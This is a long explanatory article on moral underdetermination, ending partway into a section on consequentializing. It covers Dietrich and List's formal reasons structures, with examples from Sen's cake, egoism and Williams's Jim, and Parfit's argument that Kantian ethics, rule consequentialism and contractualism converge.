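# The Moral Underdetermination Problem: How Different Reasons Can Explain the Same Moral Judgments

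## What does it mean that moral judgments underdetermine the reasons behind them?

Moral underdetermination occurs when rival accounts of why acts are right or wrong fit the same judgments about which acts are right or wrong. Two people may agree, for instance, that a doctor ought to tell a patient the diagnosis. One thinks so because the patient has a right to know, the other because informed patients look after themselves better. A third person cannot tell from their agreement which of them has the reason right, and still could not if a thousand more people agreed about the doctor.

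According to Baumann's *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, the first book-length study of the subject, a moral theory should both account for our considered judgments about particular cases and explain them. The problem arises because two rival theories can account for the same judgments perfectly well yet explain them differently. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, a paper that applies decision theory to ethics, named this problem "the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content" and provided a formal language for stating it. Baumann credits them with the first explicit comparison between this problem and an older one about scientific theories and their evidence.

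### Verdicts, options and contexts

A verdict is a judgment that an option is permissible, required or forbidden in a given context. An option is something the agent, the person who has to choose, could do. The context is the situation, including the options open to the agent.

The definition has to include the context because the same act can be fine in one situation and wrong in another. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest a big, a medium and a small piece of cake, and politeness forbids taking the biggest. The guest may take the medium piece. But if the big piece is gone, the medium one is the biggest on offer, and taking it is rude, even though the piece itself is the same.

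Dietrich and List write $K$ for a context and $[K]$ for the set of options available in it. A moral theory determines which of those options are permissible, and $R(K)$ is the set of permissible options. With all three pieces on the plate, $R(K)$ contains the medium and the small piece; with two pieces left, it contains only the small one. If $R(K)$ has a single member, that option is required. The definition also allows $R(K)$ to be empty, in which case every available option is wrong and the agent faces a moral dilemma.

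The rightness function $R$ assigns to every context its set of permissible options. It states a theory's deontic content, meaning all the verdicts the theory gives in the contexts it covers. The function is like a table that lists the permissible options for each context. An agent with this table would know what to do in every situation, but the table does not include the reasons why those options are permissible.

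### What a reasons structure adds

Dietrich and List build their account of reasons from properties of options. Some properties belong to an option whatever the situation, such as a meal being vegetarian. Others also depend on the situation. A meal can be the most calorific dish on one menu and not on another, and the medium piece of cake is the biggest on offer only when the big one is absent. A third kind belongs to the context alone, such as the menu having at least two dishes. Before building any account of the reasons, a theorist has to decide which properties are admissible, meaning that they are candidates for moral relevance.

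A reasons structure then has two parts:

- a relevance function $N$, which assigns to each context $K$ the set $N(K)$ of normatively relevant properties, the ones that count for or against choosing an option there;
- a weighing relation, written $\trianglerighteq$, which ranks sets of properties. If $S \trianglerighteq S'$, the set $S$ weakly outweighs the set $S'$: it beats it or ties with it.

The relevance function settles what matters, and the weighing relation settles how it matters. To get from these to a verdict, take an option $x$ in context $K$, list all its admissible properties, and strike out those that are not relevant in $K$. What remains is $N(x,K)$, the set of relevant properties that $x$ has there. Do the same for every other available option and compare the sets. The option is permissible when its set weakly outweighs the set of every available option:

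$$R(K) = \{\, x \in [K] : N(x,K) \trianglerighteq N(y,K) \text{ for every } y \in [K] \,\}$$

One relevant property, being the biggest piece on offer, is enough to produce and explain both of Sen's verdicts about the cake, provided the weighing relation ranks lacking this property above having it. With three pieces, the big one has the property and the other two lack it, so the other two tie with each other and rank above the big one. When only the medium and small pieces are left, the medium one has the property, so only the small one is permissible.

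A theory's relevant properties and its ranking of sets of those properties can vary independently. Dietrich and List describe a theory, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", on which the relevant properties are violations of rights and a smaller set of violations outweighs a larger one. An agent who can only choose between one violation and five should then commit the one. A stricter theory keeps the same relevant properties but changes the ranking, so that only the empty set, meaning no violations, outweighs anything. Under this theory, neither option is permissible for the same agent.

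Dietrich and List place few restrictions on the weighing relation. It may leave some pairs of sets unranked, and it may even contain cycles. The simplest and most familiar kind is additive. Each property has a positive or negative number as its weight, and one set weakly outweighs another when the sum of its weights is at least as great. This makes precise the everyday idea that reasons have strengths and that the stronger side wins. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit build on the same idea in their machine ethics paper, *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*. They describe it as an influential philosophical account of the structure of morality, in which reasons of different weights interact to determine whether an act is required, forbidden or permissible.

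### Two verdicts and three explanations

A small example shows how many different reasons can fit the same verdicts. Suppose only three properties are admissible: preventing an injury (H), keeping a promise (P) and telling a truth (T). An option may have any, all or none of them.

In one case, a woman can stay with a child who is about to fall from a wall, which has H alone, or leave to keep an appointment she promised to keep, which has P alone. In another, a violent man asks her which way his victim ran. She can mislead him, which has H alone, or answer him correctly, which has T alone. Suppose everyone she consults agrees that the option with H is the only permissible one in each case, so she must stay with the child and mislead the man.

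Here are three reasons structures that yield both verdicts. The last two columns compare the total weight of the relevant properties on each side.

| Structure | Relevant properties | Weights | H alone against P alone | H alone against T alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | H, P, T | H 3, P 1, T 1 | 3 against 1 | 3 against 1 |
| B | H, P, T | H 3, P 2, T 2 | 3 against 2 | 3 against 2 |
| C | H only | H 3 | 3 against 0 | 3 against 0 |

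A person who reasons as in A thinks that promises and truthfulness count for something, but not much compared with an injury. Someone who reasons as in B thinks they count for a lot, and that the injury outweighs them by a narrower margin. Someone who accepts C thinks that the promise and the truth were irrelevant, and that the woman would have been mistaken to consider them. Of these three moral outlooks, A and B share a relevance function but differ in the weighing relation, while C has a different relevance function. Since $N(K)$ contains only H, keeping the appointment has no relevant properties under C, and its total is zero.

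Other candidates also fit the verdicts. If all three properties matter and their weights add, the two unanimous verdicts that preventing an injury beats keeping a promise and beats telling a truth require only that H weigh more than P and more than T. P could have a weight of −5, so that keeping a promise counted *against* an option, and both verdicts would be the same. The verdicts therefore do not establish even that keeping a promise counts in an option's favour, so although most people are sure that it does, they cannot have learned it from these two cases.

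Changing the numbers does not always change the structure, though. If we double all the weights in A, to 6, 2 and 2, every set of properties keeps its place in the ranking, so the weighing relation is the same, written on a different scale. Baumann's chapter *Underdetermination in Science* makes a similar point about Celsius and Fahrenheit: two forecasts that differ only in their units do not disagree about the weather, and two theories that differ only in this way are not an interesting case of underdetermination. But no rescaling turns A's weights of 3, 1 and 1 into B's 3, 2 and 2, and the two structures rank some sets of properties differently.

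### A finite sample and all possible verdicts

That difference in order means that A and B imply different verdicts in at least one case that nobody in the example has yet judged. An option can have or lack each of the three properties, so there are eight possible combinations of properties and 28 possible choices between two options with different combinations. The example used two of these choices. A, B and C imply different verdicts on some of the other 26, and a firm verdict on any one of those would rule out at least one of the three.

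This is underdetermination by a finite sample, in which several reasons structures fit the verdicts collected so far but disagree about some other case. Collecting more verdicts could in principle resolve it, but the number of cases grows quickly. With ten properties instead of three, there are 1,024 profiles and more than half a million pairs, not counting choices among three options. No one will judge them all, but someone could give any one of the missing verdicts, and a well-chosen question can rule out many candidate structures at once.

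Underdetermination by all verdicts is a different problem. Even if we knew the correct verdict for every possible context, and so knew the whole rightness function, more than one reasons structure might still yield it. Suppose two people agree about every possible case. One holds that acts are right because of the balance of injuries, promises and truths, weighed as in A. The other holds that acts are right because God allows them, and believes that God, in every possible case, allows exactly the acts that come out on top in A. They disagree about why the woman should stay, since one thinks the reason is the child and the other thinks it is that God's will leaves her no other choice. But they would give the same verdict on any new case.

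Theories related in this way are deontically equivalent, meaning that they give the same verdict in every possible case. Dietrich and List argue that more than one reasons structure will often explain the same rightness function. How often this happens, and with what kinds of reasons structure, depends heavily on which properties one admits as candidates for moral relevance. Someone who doesn't admit "God allows it" rules out the rival in the example before asking whether it fits the verdicts.

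Most of the confusion about moral underdetermination comes from conflating these two predicaments. When a researcher finds that two accounts fit a thousand collected judgments, some other judgment might still distinguish them, and the obvious next step is to look for one. A critic makes the opposite mistake by answering a claim of deontic equivalence with a proposal to gather more cases. If the two theories really are equivalent, both will fit the new cases too.

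Philosophers of science have faced the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes cases where the present evidence does not decide between theories from cases where no possible evidence could, and attributes much argument at cross-purposes to the failure to distinguish kinds of underdetermination. It also reports a sharper criticism by the philosopher Larry Laudan, that writers who draw radical conclusions about the limits of scientific reason establish a weak and rather trivial form of underdetermination, then draw conclusions that require a strong one. Anyone who argues from underdetermined moral judgments to scepticism about moral reasons is open to the same criticism unless they say which kind they mean.

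"All verdicts" must also mean all possible verdicts, not just those people will actually give. People will only ever judge finitely many cases. Two structures that fit all of those judgments might still imply different verdicts on a case that never came up, and they would then be rivals of the finite-sample kind, however large the sample.

### The parallel with scientific theories

The idea of underdetermination came into ethics from physics through two writers. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, argued in a 1906 book that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also depends on many other assumptions, including some about how the instruments work. When a prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. Duhem also pointed out that an experiment cannot establish a theory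 by eliminating its competitors, because physicists can never be sure they have thought of them all.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all human knowledge. Dietrich and List take as their model his 1975 paper on empirically equivalent systems of the world, in which distinct theories can explain the same observations but make different claims about what nobody observes. In the moral problem, moral judgments take the place of observations, and reasons take the place of what is unobserved.

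Both predicaments have counterparts in science. For a time, people thought that Ptolemy's system, with the earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the sun there, could each account for all the available observations of the planets. New evidence can settle rivalries of this sort. Quine, however, had in mind theories that would remain tied after all the evidence that anyone could ever have. Whether real science contains many such pairs is disputed. Some philosophers construct a rival to any given theory by supposing that all its observable consequences are true but the theory itself is false. Critics answer that no working scientist would take such a rival seriously.

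*Underdetermination in Science* reduces the common structure to three conditions, and A, B and C meet all of them. First, there are two classes of claims, here the verdicts and the accounts of the reasons behind them. Second, inference goes only from the accounts to the verdicts. We can derive the verdict that the woman should stay from A and a description of the child on the wall, but we can't derive A from that verdict. Third, the rival accounts cannot all be true.

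An account "fits" here as long as it yields the verdicts, which is a weak requirement. Baumann's chapter gives the example of creationists who hold that God made the earth in 4004 BCE and planted older-looking fossils to deceive us. Their story can be made to entail every observation that standard geology entails, yet hardly anyone concludes that the fossils support the two equally well. The same may be true of reasons. A, B and C all yield the two verdicts, but some further standard might still favour one of them. Almost nobody would entertain the −5 for keeping a promise, which suggests that people do apply further standards.

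Baumann compares only the structure of underdetermination in science and ethics, without assuming that moral facts are like physical ones or that if science has an underdetermination problem, ethics must have one too.

### Other problems under the same name

Baumann distinguishes the moral problem from two others that sound like it. The first is the claim that non-moral facts do not settle which moral theory is correct. That may well be true, but the evidence in the present problem consists of judgments about right and wrong. The second is the complaint that our moral judgments are too vague, or shared by too few people, to support any theory. In the example, the problem arose even though everyone agreed without hesitation about the child and the violent man.

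Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, uses a very similar name for the converse problem, in which a person weighs the reasons on each side and they show neither that one option is better nor that the two are equally good. One of Kozlovski's examples, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, where the reasons make both eligible but don't single out either.

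## How can different reasons give the same verdict in every case?

Ethical egoism is the theory that each person ought to do whatever is best for themselves. Few philosophers accept it, but its verdicts are easy to work out. Dietrich and List use it to construct two reasons structures that give the same verdict in every possible case.

In their version, an option is a distribution of welfare, a list with one number for each person, and the context includes who is choosing. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only people and there are two options. Option $x$ gives Ann 5 and Ben 2, and option $y$ gives Ann 3 and Ben 4. According to egoism, Ann must choose $x$ and Ben must choose $y$.

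One explanation is that different things matter for different agents. When Ann is choosing, the relevant properties have the form "Ann's welfare is $w$", and when Ben is choosing, they have the form "Ben's welfare is $w$". Another is that the same thing matters for every agent, namely the agent's own welfare. On both explanations, a higher level of welfare outweighs a lower one.

| Who chooses | If named people's welfare matters: $x$ against $y$ | If the agent's own welfare matters: $x$ against $y$ | Only permissible option |
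|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann's welfare is 5, against 3 | the agent's own welfare is 5, against 3 | $x$ |
| Ben | Ben's welfare is 2, against 4 | the agent's own welfare is 2, against 4 | $y$ |

The agreement does not depend on these numbers. Whenever Ann is the agent, an option has the property "Ann's welfare is $w$" exactly when it has the property "the agent's own welfare is $w$". Both structures rank options with higher values of $w$ above those with lower values. The same holds for Ben, for any number of other people and for any set of available distributions, so no further case could make their verdicts differ.

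Egoism's verdicts depend on who is choosing, so any structure that yields them must represent that dependence somewhere. If the properties that matter concern the welfare of named people, the dependence is in the relevance function, which lists Ann's welfare when Ann is choosing and Ben's when Ben is. These properties are facts about the outcome alone. If the property that matters is the agent's own welfare, the relevance function is the same for everyone and the dependence is in the property. A complete description of a welfare distribution does not settle whether the agent's own welfare is 5, because it does not specify who the agent is.

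We can also build the dependence into the weighing. Dietrich and List describe a theory on which parents should promote the welfare of all children but count their own child's welfare twice. Alf is Alfie's parent and Bert is Bertie's. Suppose that one option gives Alfie 4 and Bertie 1, and a second gives Alfie 2 and Bertie 4. Alf's weighted totals are 9 and 8, so he must choose the first option. Bert's are 6 and 10, so he must choose the second. At least three explanations give these same verdicts. On one, both children's welfare matters to both parents, but each parent has a different weighing relation. Another keeps a single weighing relation and counts the agent's identity among the relevant properties. A third replaces the children's names with "the agent's child" and "the other child", and gives double weight to the welfare of the agent's child.

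### Which verdicts have a reasons structure at all?

Given a list of admissible properties, some rightness functions have no reasons structure. Dietrich and List's main theorem identifies the ones that do. They adapted it from their 2016 paper, *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence*, which is about how people choose rather than how they ought to choose.

An option's profile in a context is the set of all the admissible properties it has there. A profile $S$ is "sometimes choice-worthy in the presence of" a profile $S'$ if, in at least one context, an option with profile $S$ is permissible and an option with profile $S'$ is available. Axiom 2 requires any option $x$ to be permissible in any context $K$ where its profile is sometimes choice-worthy in the presence of the profile of each available option. According to the theorem, a rightness function has a reasons structure if and only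 if it satisfies this axiom.

In other words, an option must be permissible if its profile has been permissible alongside every profile now on the menu, even if in different contexts. Suppose someone thinks it permissible to visit a friend when the only alternative is to finish some work, and also when the only alternative is to rest, but wrong when both alternatives are open. If the admissible properties describe only the three acts, these verdicts break the axiom. To keep the verdicts, that person has to identify something about the larger menu that makes the visit wrong and admit it as a property. The axiom also requires two options with the same profile in the same context to get the same verdict. If one is permissible, their shared profile has been permissible alongside every profile on the menu, so the other must be permissible too.

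Half of the theorem's proof is a recipe for producing reasons. The other half starts from a reasons structure. A profile includes the properties of the context, and Dietrich and List require the same properties to be relevant in any two contexts with the same context properties. So whenever two given profiles are compared, the same properties are relevant, and the weighing relation ranks the two in the same way. If the profile of $x$ weakly outweighs each of its present rivals in other contexts, it also does so in the present one, which makes $x$ permissible.

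For the converse, we have to build a structure from the verdicts. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Reason-Based Rationalization*, a working paper on individual choice, do this by making every admissible property relevant in every context. They then let $S$ weakly outweigh $S'$ whenever $S$ is sometimes choice-worthy in the presence of $S'$. A permissible option outweighs its rivals by construction, and Axiom 2 ensures that no other option does. The construction therefore always works when the axiom holds, but it involves no moral thought, since even the colour of the agent's shoes becomes relevant if it is listed as an admissible property.

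### Sen's slices of cake

The cake example from Sen's (1993) *Internal Consistency of Choice* shows why it matters that the axiom concerns profiles and not options. When the plate holds a big slice $x$, a medium slice $y$ and a small slice $z$, politeness permits taking $y$ or $z$, but once $x$ is gone, it permits taking only $z$.

No single ranking of the slices can explain these verdicts if the permissible slices are always those that rank at least as high as everything on the plate. Since $y$ is permissible when all three are there, it must rank at least as high as both itself and $z$. But $y$ is wrong when only $y$ and $z$ are left, so it must fail to rank at least as high as one of them. This contradiction arises even if the ranking is not transitive or complete.

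Introducing properties does not solve the problem if "big", "medium" and "small" are the only admissible ones, because each slice then has the same profile on every plate. It does if we also admit "polite", a property that a slice has when it is not the biggest on offer. The medium slice then has the profile {medium, polite} on the plate of three and {medium} on the plate of two, so its being permissible on the first plate no longer implies that it is permissible on the second. A structure on which "polite" is the only relevant property, and having it outweighs lacking it, gives both verdicts.

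This structure is equivalent to the earlier one, which counted against a slice that it was the biggest on offer. One guest wants to be courteous and the other wants to avoid greed, but they will always make the same choice from the same slices.

Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, use a norm as this outside element. They keep a ranking of the options but apply it only to those that the norm allows. The norm rules out the biggest slice, and the ranking, on which $y$ and $z$ tie, determines the choice among the remaining slices. Dietrich and List's working paper calls this account partly reason-based because it gives a reason for avoiding the biggest slice but none for the order of the others.

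### Six forms a moral theory can take

Dietrich and List use reasons structures to define six familiar distinctions between moral theories. For each distinction, they ask whether every rightness function that has a reasons structure also has one of the given form, with the same admissible properties. The table has two rows for agent-neutrality because they define it in two ways.

| Form | What it requires | Always available? | What would change or qualify the answer |
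|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Only properties that an option has whatever the context are relevant | No | Redescribing the options makes it available |
| Universalist | The same properties are relevant in every context | Yes | Context-related properties may have to be relevant |
| Agent-neutral (constant relevance) | The relevant properties do not change with the agent | Yes | Properties that refer to the agent may have to be relevant |
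| Agent-neutral (no reference to the agent) | No relevant property depends on who is choosing | No | Redescribing the options makes it available |
| Monistic | Each option has exactly one relevant property in each context | No | Admitting compound properties makes it available |
| Teleological | The weighing relation is transitive and reflexive | No | Further properties can restore transitivity; some dilemmas rule out reflexivity |
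| Atomistic | Adding the same properties to both sides never changes how they rank | No | Admitting compound properties makes it available |

Dietrich and List use the cake as their counterexample for consequentialism, since whether a slice is polite depends on the menu. Their footnote includes a caveat that deserves more prominence. Suppose "the big slice is on offer" is an admissible context property. The relevance function can then vary with it, so that the relevant property is "medium or small" when the big slice is there and "small" when it is not. Both are fixed features of the slices, so the structure counts as consequentialist. It gives the right verdicts but is a terrible account of politeness. Dietrich and List exclude such structures by assuming that the admissible properties are not artificially rich, so their conclusion that no consequentialist structure fits the case depends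 on a judgment about which properties to admit.

To discuss agent-neutrality, Dietrich and List use a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine if Jim, a passer-by, kills one. Under a theory that forbids killing and distinguishes sharply between killing and letting others kill, Jim must decline. If the captain had to choose between the same two outcomes, the theory would require him to let Jim kill one person rather than kill ten himself. The number of deaths cannot explain both verdicts, because they are opposite even though the outcomes are the same. Dietrich and List add the property that the option "involves an act of killing by the chooser". The option in which ten people die has this property for the captain but not for Jim.

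Dietrich and List's example for monism is a choice between curing one young person of a terminal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, and saving several billion from a very slight one. They stipulate welfare totals of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, respectively. Many people think we should save the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but the one rather than the billions. The philosopher Larry Temkin takes such intuitions as evidence that "better than" is not transitive. Dietrich and List add a second relevant property, disrespect. Helping the billions has this property only when curing the young person is also an option. Any option without the property ranks above any option with it, and otherwise the option with the larger welfare total ranks higher.

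Combining disrespect with welfare totals gives all three verdicts with a transitive weighing relation, but both properties are needed. Disrespect alone doesn't explain why we should prefer the 10,000 to the one. Welfare totals alone could fit the three pairs if the ranking were circular, but then nothing would be permissible when all three options are available, under the rule that a permissible option must outweigh or tie with every alternative. If we count disrespect as well, we should save the 10,000 in that case.

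The philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects atomism, holding that the same feature can count against an act in one case and in favour of it in another. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it when the point is to protest against the law. Suppose an ordinary legal act ranks above an ordinary illegal one, but an illegal protest ranks above a legal protest. Adding "protest" to both acts reverses their ranking, so no fixed weights for "illegal" and "protest" can produce both rankings.

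The answer about teleology is the least settled of the six. Dietrich and List construct a case with three options, $x$, $y$ and $z$, in which $y$ is wrong whenever $x$ is available and everything else is always permissible. If each option has one property of its own and no other properties are admissible, the weighing relation must be intransitive, because $y$'s property ties with $z$'s and $z$'s ties with $x$'s, but $x$'s outweighs $y$'s. They say they are unsure whether many plausible moral theories are like this.

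But the pattern is plausible. In Raz's choice between law and the clarinet, either is permissible. Suppose we add a second law career, the same as the first but slightly better paid. It may well be wrong, or at least foolish, to take the worse-paid law job when the better-paid one is available, but still all right to play the clarinet. These verdicts match the pattern exactly if $x$ is the better-paid job, $y$ the worse-paid one and $z$ the clarinet.

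We can keep the weighing relation transitive here if we change the rule that takes us from the relation to the verdicts. So far, an option has been permissible if its relevant properties weakly outweigh those of every alternative. Dietrich and List also consider a rule on which an option is permissible if no alternative strictly outweighs it. With this rule, we can leave the clarinet unranked against both law jobs, so that it neither outweighs them nor is outweighed by them. The better-paid law job still outweighs the worse-paid one, and the relation remains transitive.

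They prove that any rightness function with a structure under this alternative rule also has one under the original rule, with the same admissible properties. To construct that structure, we replace every gap in the weighing relation with a tie. So the verdicts fit both the claim that the reasons for the two careers are equally strong and the claim that we can't compare them. As the clarinet example shows, the weighing relation may no longer be transitive after this change.

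### Why universalism is always available, and what it costs

Universalism is the one distinction on which the verdicts never have any bearing. Every relativist structure, in which different properties matter in different contexts, has a universalist equivalent. Dietrich and List call this surprising, but the construction in their working paper is short:

1. List every property that is relevant in at least one context, and add all the admissible context properties.
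2. Make the whole list relevant in every context.
3. To compare two sets of properties, look at the context properties they contain. These determine which properties used to be relevant in contexts of that kind. Compare the two sets on those properties alone, exactly as before.

The working paper illustrates this with a man called Chocoholic Coco, choosing from a fruit basket. When there is no chocolate-covered fruit in it, he takes any fruit at random. When there is, the smell makes him hungry and he takes one of the largest. The natural explanation, a relativist one, is that size matters to Coco when he smells chocolate and nothing matters to him when he doesn't. In the universalist explanation, size and the presence of chocolate always matter to him. All fruits rank equally when there is no chocolate and larger ones rank higher when there is, so this explanation fits the same choices as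 the relativist one.

But the chocolate has oddly changed from the cause of Coco's interest in size into one of the things he cares about. The same happens in ethics. A relativist might think that local customs determine what matters, so that welfare matters in one society and entitlements in another. The universalist equivalent is that welfare, entitlements and local customs matter everywhere, and that the customs affect how much everything else matters. A person could reasonably reject the universalist view while accepting all its verdicts.

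Making a theory universalist therefore requires more properties to matter, including properties of the context. Consequentialist structures exclude such properties, so the theory may have to give up its consequentialism. Egoism is an example. If the relevant properties are the welfare levels of named people, the structure is consequentialist and relativist; if they are levels of the agent's own welfare, it is universalist and non-consequentialist. No structure for egoism can be both universalist and consequentialist, because if the same properties mattered in every context and all were fixed properties of the options, Ann and Ben would get the same verdict whenever they faced the same options.

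The result also weakens one argument for relativism. The same act could be right in one society and wrong in another even if the same properties matter in both, because the act or its setting could have different properties in each. So a real difference in whether the act is right does not show that different things matter in the two societies.

### Two ways to make anything fit

Most of the "no" answers in the table depend on keeping the options and the admissible properties fixed. Dietrich and List show that the limits almost disappear if we may change both freely.

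One method is to redescribe the options. The obvious reply to Sen is that taking a medium slice from a plate of three is a different option from taking one from a plate of two, because the first is polite and the second is rude, so we can rank them differently without contradiction. If we go further and write the whole context into every option, we replace $x$ with the pair $\langle x, K \rangle$, "option $x$ as chosen in context $K$", and each new option occurs in only one context. We can then fit any set of verdicts by letting the permissible options in each context tie with one another and rank above the impermissible ones. This would work even if we chose the verdicts by tossing a coin. The resulting ranking only restates the verdicts, and we can no longer ask whether an option that is permissible in one context would be permissible in another.

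In his blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Wolfgang Schwarz takes a sensible middle position between describing the alternatives without context and describing them with all of it. He proposes that the descriptions should specify at least everything that matters to the agent. Describing only the biscuit isn't enough, because people also care whether taking it would be polite. This seems right, but it means that we need some idea of what matters before we can describe the alternatives, so the descriptions can't be neutral evidence about what matters.

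The other method leaves the options alone and adds properties. For each option and context, admit the property

$$P_{x,K}: \text{ the option is } x \text{ and the context is } K.$$

Dietrich and List call such a property maximally specific, since only one option in one context has it. If we treat all of these properties as relevant in every context, and let $\{P_{x,K}\}$ weakly outweigh $\{P_{y,K}\}$ if and only if $x$ is permissible in $K$ and $y$ is available there, then every possible rightness function has a reasons structure. Axiom 2 holds trivially, because each profile occurs in only one context, so there are no verdicts on it from other contexts to compare. But if the guest asks why she should take the small slice, she learns nothing from the answer that being the small slice on this plate outweighs being the medium slice on this plate.

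These properties also produce a monistic and atomistic structure, since each option has only one of them. A subtler way to get this structure preserves more of the original theory. In the earlier example, an option may or may not prevent an injury, keep a promise or tell a truth, which gives eight possible combinations. We can treat each combination as a single compound property, such as "prevents an injury and keeps a promise but tells no truth", and rank the eight compounds exactly as the original theory ranked the combinations. Every verdict stays the same, and each option now has just one relevant property. A pluralist about value would say, with some justice, that the compounds are still made up of the three old values.

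### Why so much depends on the admissible properties

We can see the effect of the admissible properties by counting how many relevance functions fit the polite guest's verdicts on all seven plates that can be made from Sen's three slices.

| Admissible properties | Relevance functions that fit |
|---|---|
| big, medium, small | 0 |
| polite | 1 |
| big, medium, small, polite | 8 |
| big, medium, small, polite, biggest on offer | 24 |

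None of these lists contains a context property, so the same properties must be relevant on every plate. With the four properties in the third row, "polite" has to be relevant, but each of the three sizes may be relevant or not, which gives $2^3 = 8$ possible sets of relevant properties. With five, at least one of "polite" and "biggest on offer" has to be relevant, which gives $2^5 - 2^3 = 24$. The verdicts are complete and haven't changed, but the number of possible answers about what matters has gone from none to 24. Many of these are silly because they count sizes as relevant, although size never affects the ranking once politeness is settled. Even if we discard those, we still can't choose between courtesy and avoiding greed.

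Adding admissible properties therefore gives more sets of verdicts at least one reasons structure, and may give additional structures to sets that already had one. Dietrich and List conclude that we must commit, at least provisionally, to a hypothesis about which properties are admissible before we can usefully ask whether a set of verdicts has a reasons structure. They suggest naturalness, simplicity or salience to humans as possible criteria, but do not defend a particular list.

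Schwarz raises a difficulty that remains even when every property on the list is an ordinary one. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. We would still predict your preference correctly if we said you were choosing by the colour of the cup, although the colour is not a reason for you. Schwarz calls the properties by which an agent evaluates the alternatives in a given context "selected", and he complains that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property selected. He suggests they could define a selected property as one that is a reason for the agent's preference, but the framework would then take reasons for granted and couldn't also explain what they are.

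Serving you tea in a red cup would test whether you choose by taste or colour, so if such choices are possible, the rivalry is only of the finite-sample kind. No experiment can separate "polite" from "biggest on offer", since a slice is polite exactly when it is not the biggest on offer. Schwarz's complaint is strongest in this case. The formal framework lets us write down both structures and prove that they are equivalent, but nothing in it makes one of them the guest's real reason.

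Schwarz's post also gives a reason not to count every difference in stated reasons as underdetermination. One reason to carry an umbrella is that it is raining, and another is that you will stay dry. You ultimately care about staying dry, and the rain is a reason only because it makes the umbrella a means to that end. He argues that Dietrich and List's framework models only reasons like staying dry. If one person says that the woman should stay because the child is about to fall, and another says that she should stay because this will prevent an injury, they may hold the same moral theory.

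## Do the established moral theories agree on every verdict?

The established moral theories, in their usual forms, do not agree on every verdict. According to act utilitarianism, we must always do whatever produces the most welfare overall. It therefore requires an agent to kill one innocent person if that is the only way to stop someone else from killing two and all other effects are equal. Kant based morality on respect for persons as ends in themselves, and most of his followers think this killing would be wrong. Anyone who claims that theories like these agree on every verdict therefore has to change at least one of them.

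### Parfit's convergence argument

The British philosopher Derek Parfit worried that lasting disagreement among our best moral theories might mean that there is no moral truth for them to find. In *On What Matters*, whose first two volumes appeared in 2011, he argued that the best versions of three theories agree after all. Each tells everyone to follow certain principles, but they pick out the principles differently:

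- Kantian ethics picks the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
- Rule consequentialism picks the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
- Contractualism, in the form that T. M. Scanlon gave it, picks the principles that no one could reasonably reject.

Consequentialist theories judge acts by how good their outcomes are, and utilitarianism is the best known of them. Rule consequentialism applies this test to principles rather than to single acts.

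Baumann (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, starting from the Kantian formula. Suppose a lifeguard can reach either five drowning swimmers or one, and the principle that would make things go best requires her to save the five. All six swimmers have an impartial reason to want everyone to accept this principle, since more people will live. The lone swimmer also has a strong personal reason to want a different one. Parfit holds that such personal reasons never decisively outweigh the impartial ones. Even the lone swimmer could then rationally will the principle, although refusing might be just as rational.

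This is not yet enough, because everyone might also be able to rationally will some worse principle. But the five could not rationally will a principle that requires the lifeguard to save the one instead, because they have both impartial and personal reasons against it. If this holds generally, the principles that everyone could rationally will are exactly the ones that would make things go best, and the Kantian formula leads to rule consequentialism. Parfit then adds contractualism, arguing that if only one set of principles is acceptable to everyone in this way, very likely nobody could reasonably reject that set.

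Parfit's conclusion is about principles, but verdicts on particular acts follow from principles, so Baumann infers that the three theories are deontically equivalent. Parfit does not say whether they agree in every possible case or only in the actual world. Baumann reads Parfit's later remarks as favouring agreement in every possible case, since Parfit held that fundamental normative truths do not depend on what the actual world is like.

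All three theories had to change to get this far. Kant asked whether an agent could will his own maxim, the policy on which he acts, as a universal law. Parfit dropped maxims because an egoist may keep a promise on the policy of always doing what is best for himself. Nobody could will that policy for everyone, but it would be odd to conclude that he was wrong to keep the promise. Parfit also replaced the single agent's will with everyone's, calling the result the Kantian Contractualist Formula. Scanlon's original theory allowed objections to a principle only on behalf of single individuals, so the five swimmers could not combine their objections against the one's. Parfit argued that Scanlon should drop this restriction. Consequentialists had to accept the rule version of their theory. In a third volume, Parfit tried to bring act consequentialism closer to common-sense morality, but he reconciled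 them only partly and did not endorse act consequentialism.

According to Baumann, members of all three traditions objected that Parfit misrepresents their own view and gets agreement only through a bias towards one of the others. Scanlon titled his reply "How I Am Not a Kantian". Parfit answered that he was looking for the best versions of the theories and did not mind departing from the originals.

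That answer is good enough for underdetermination, because the revised theories can be rivals even if Kant would have rejected the Kantian one. But their agreement is less surprising because two of the three are contractualist by Parfit's own description.

The premise about reasons is more vulnerable, and its critics include Michael Otsuka and Kieran Setiya. If the lone swimmer has decisive reason to prefer a principle that saves her, she cannot rationally will the one that saves the five. The six would then have no principle for this case that they could all rationally will. The Kantian formula would give the lifeguard no guidance, while rule consequentialism would still require saving the five.

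### Consequentializing

Parfit had to argue for agreement one theory at a time. In 1993, James Dreier described a general method and named it "consequentializing." The method takes whatever features of acts matter in a theory and builds them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence.

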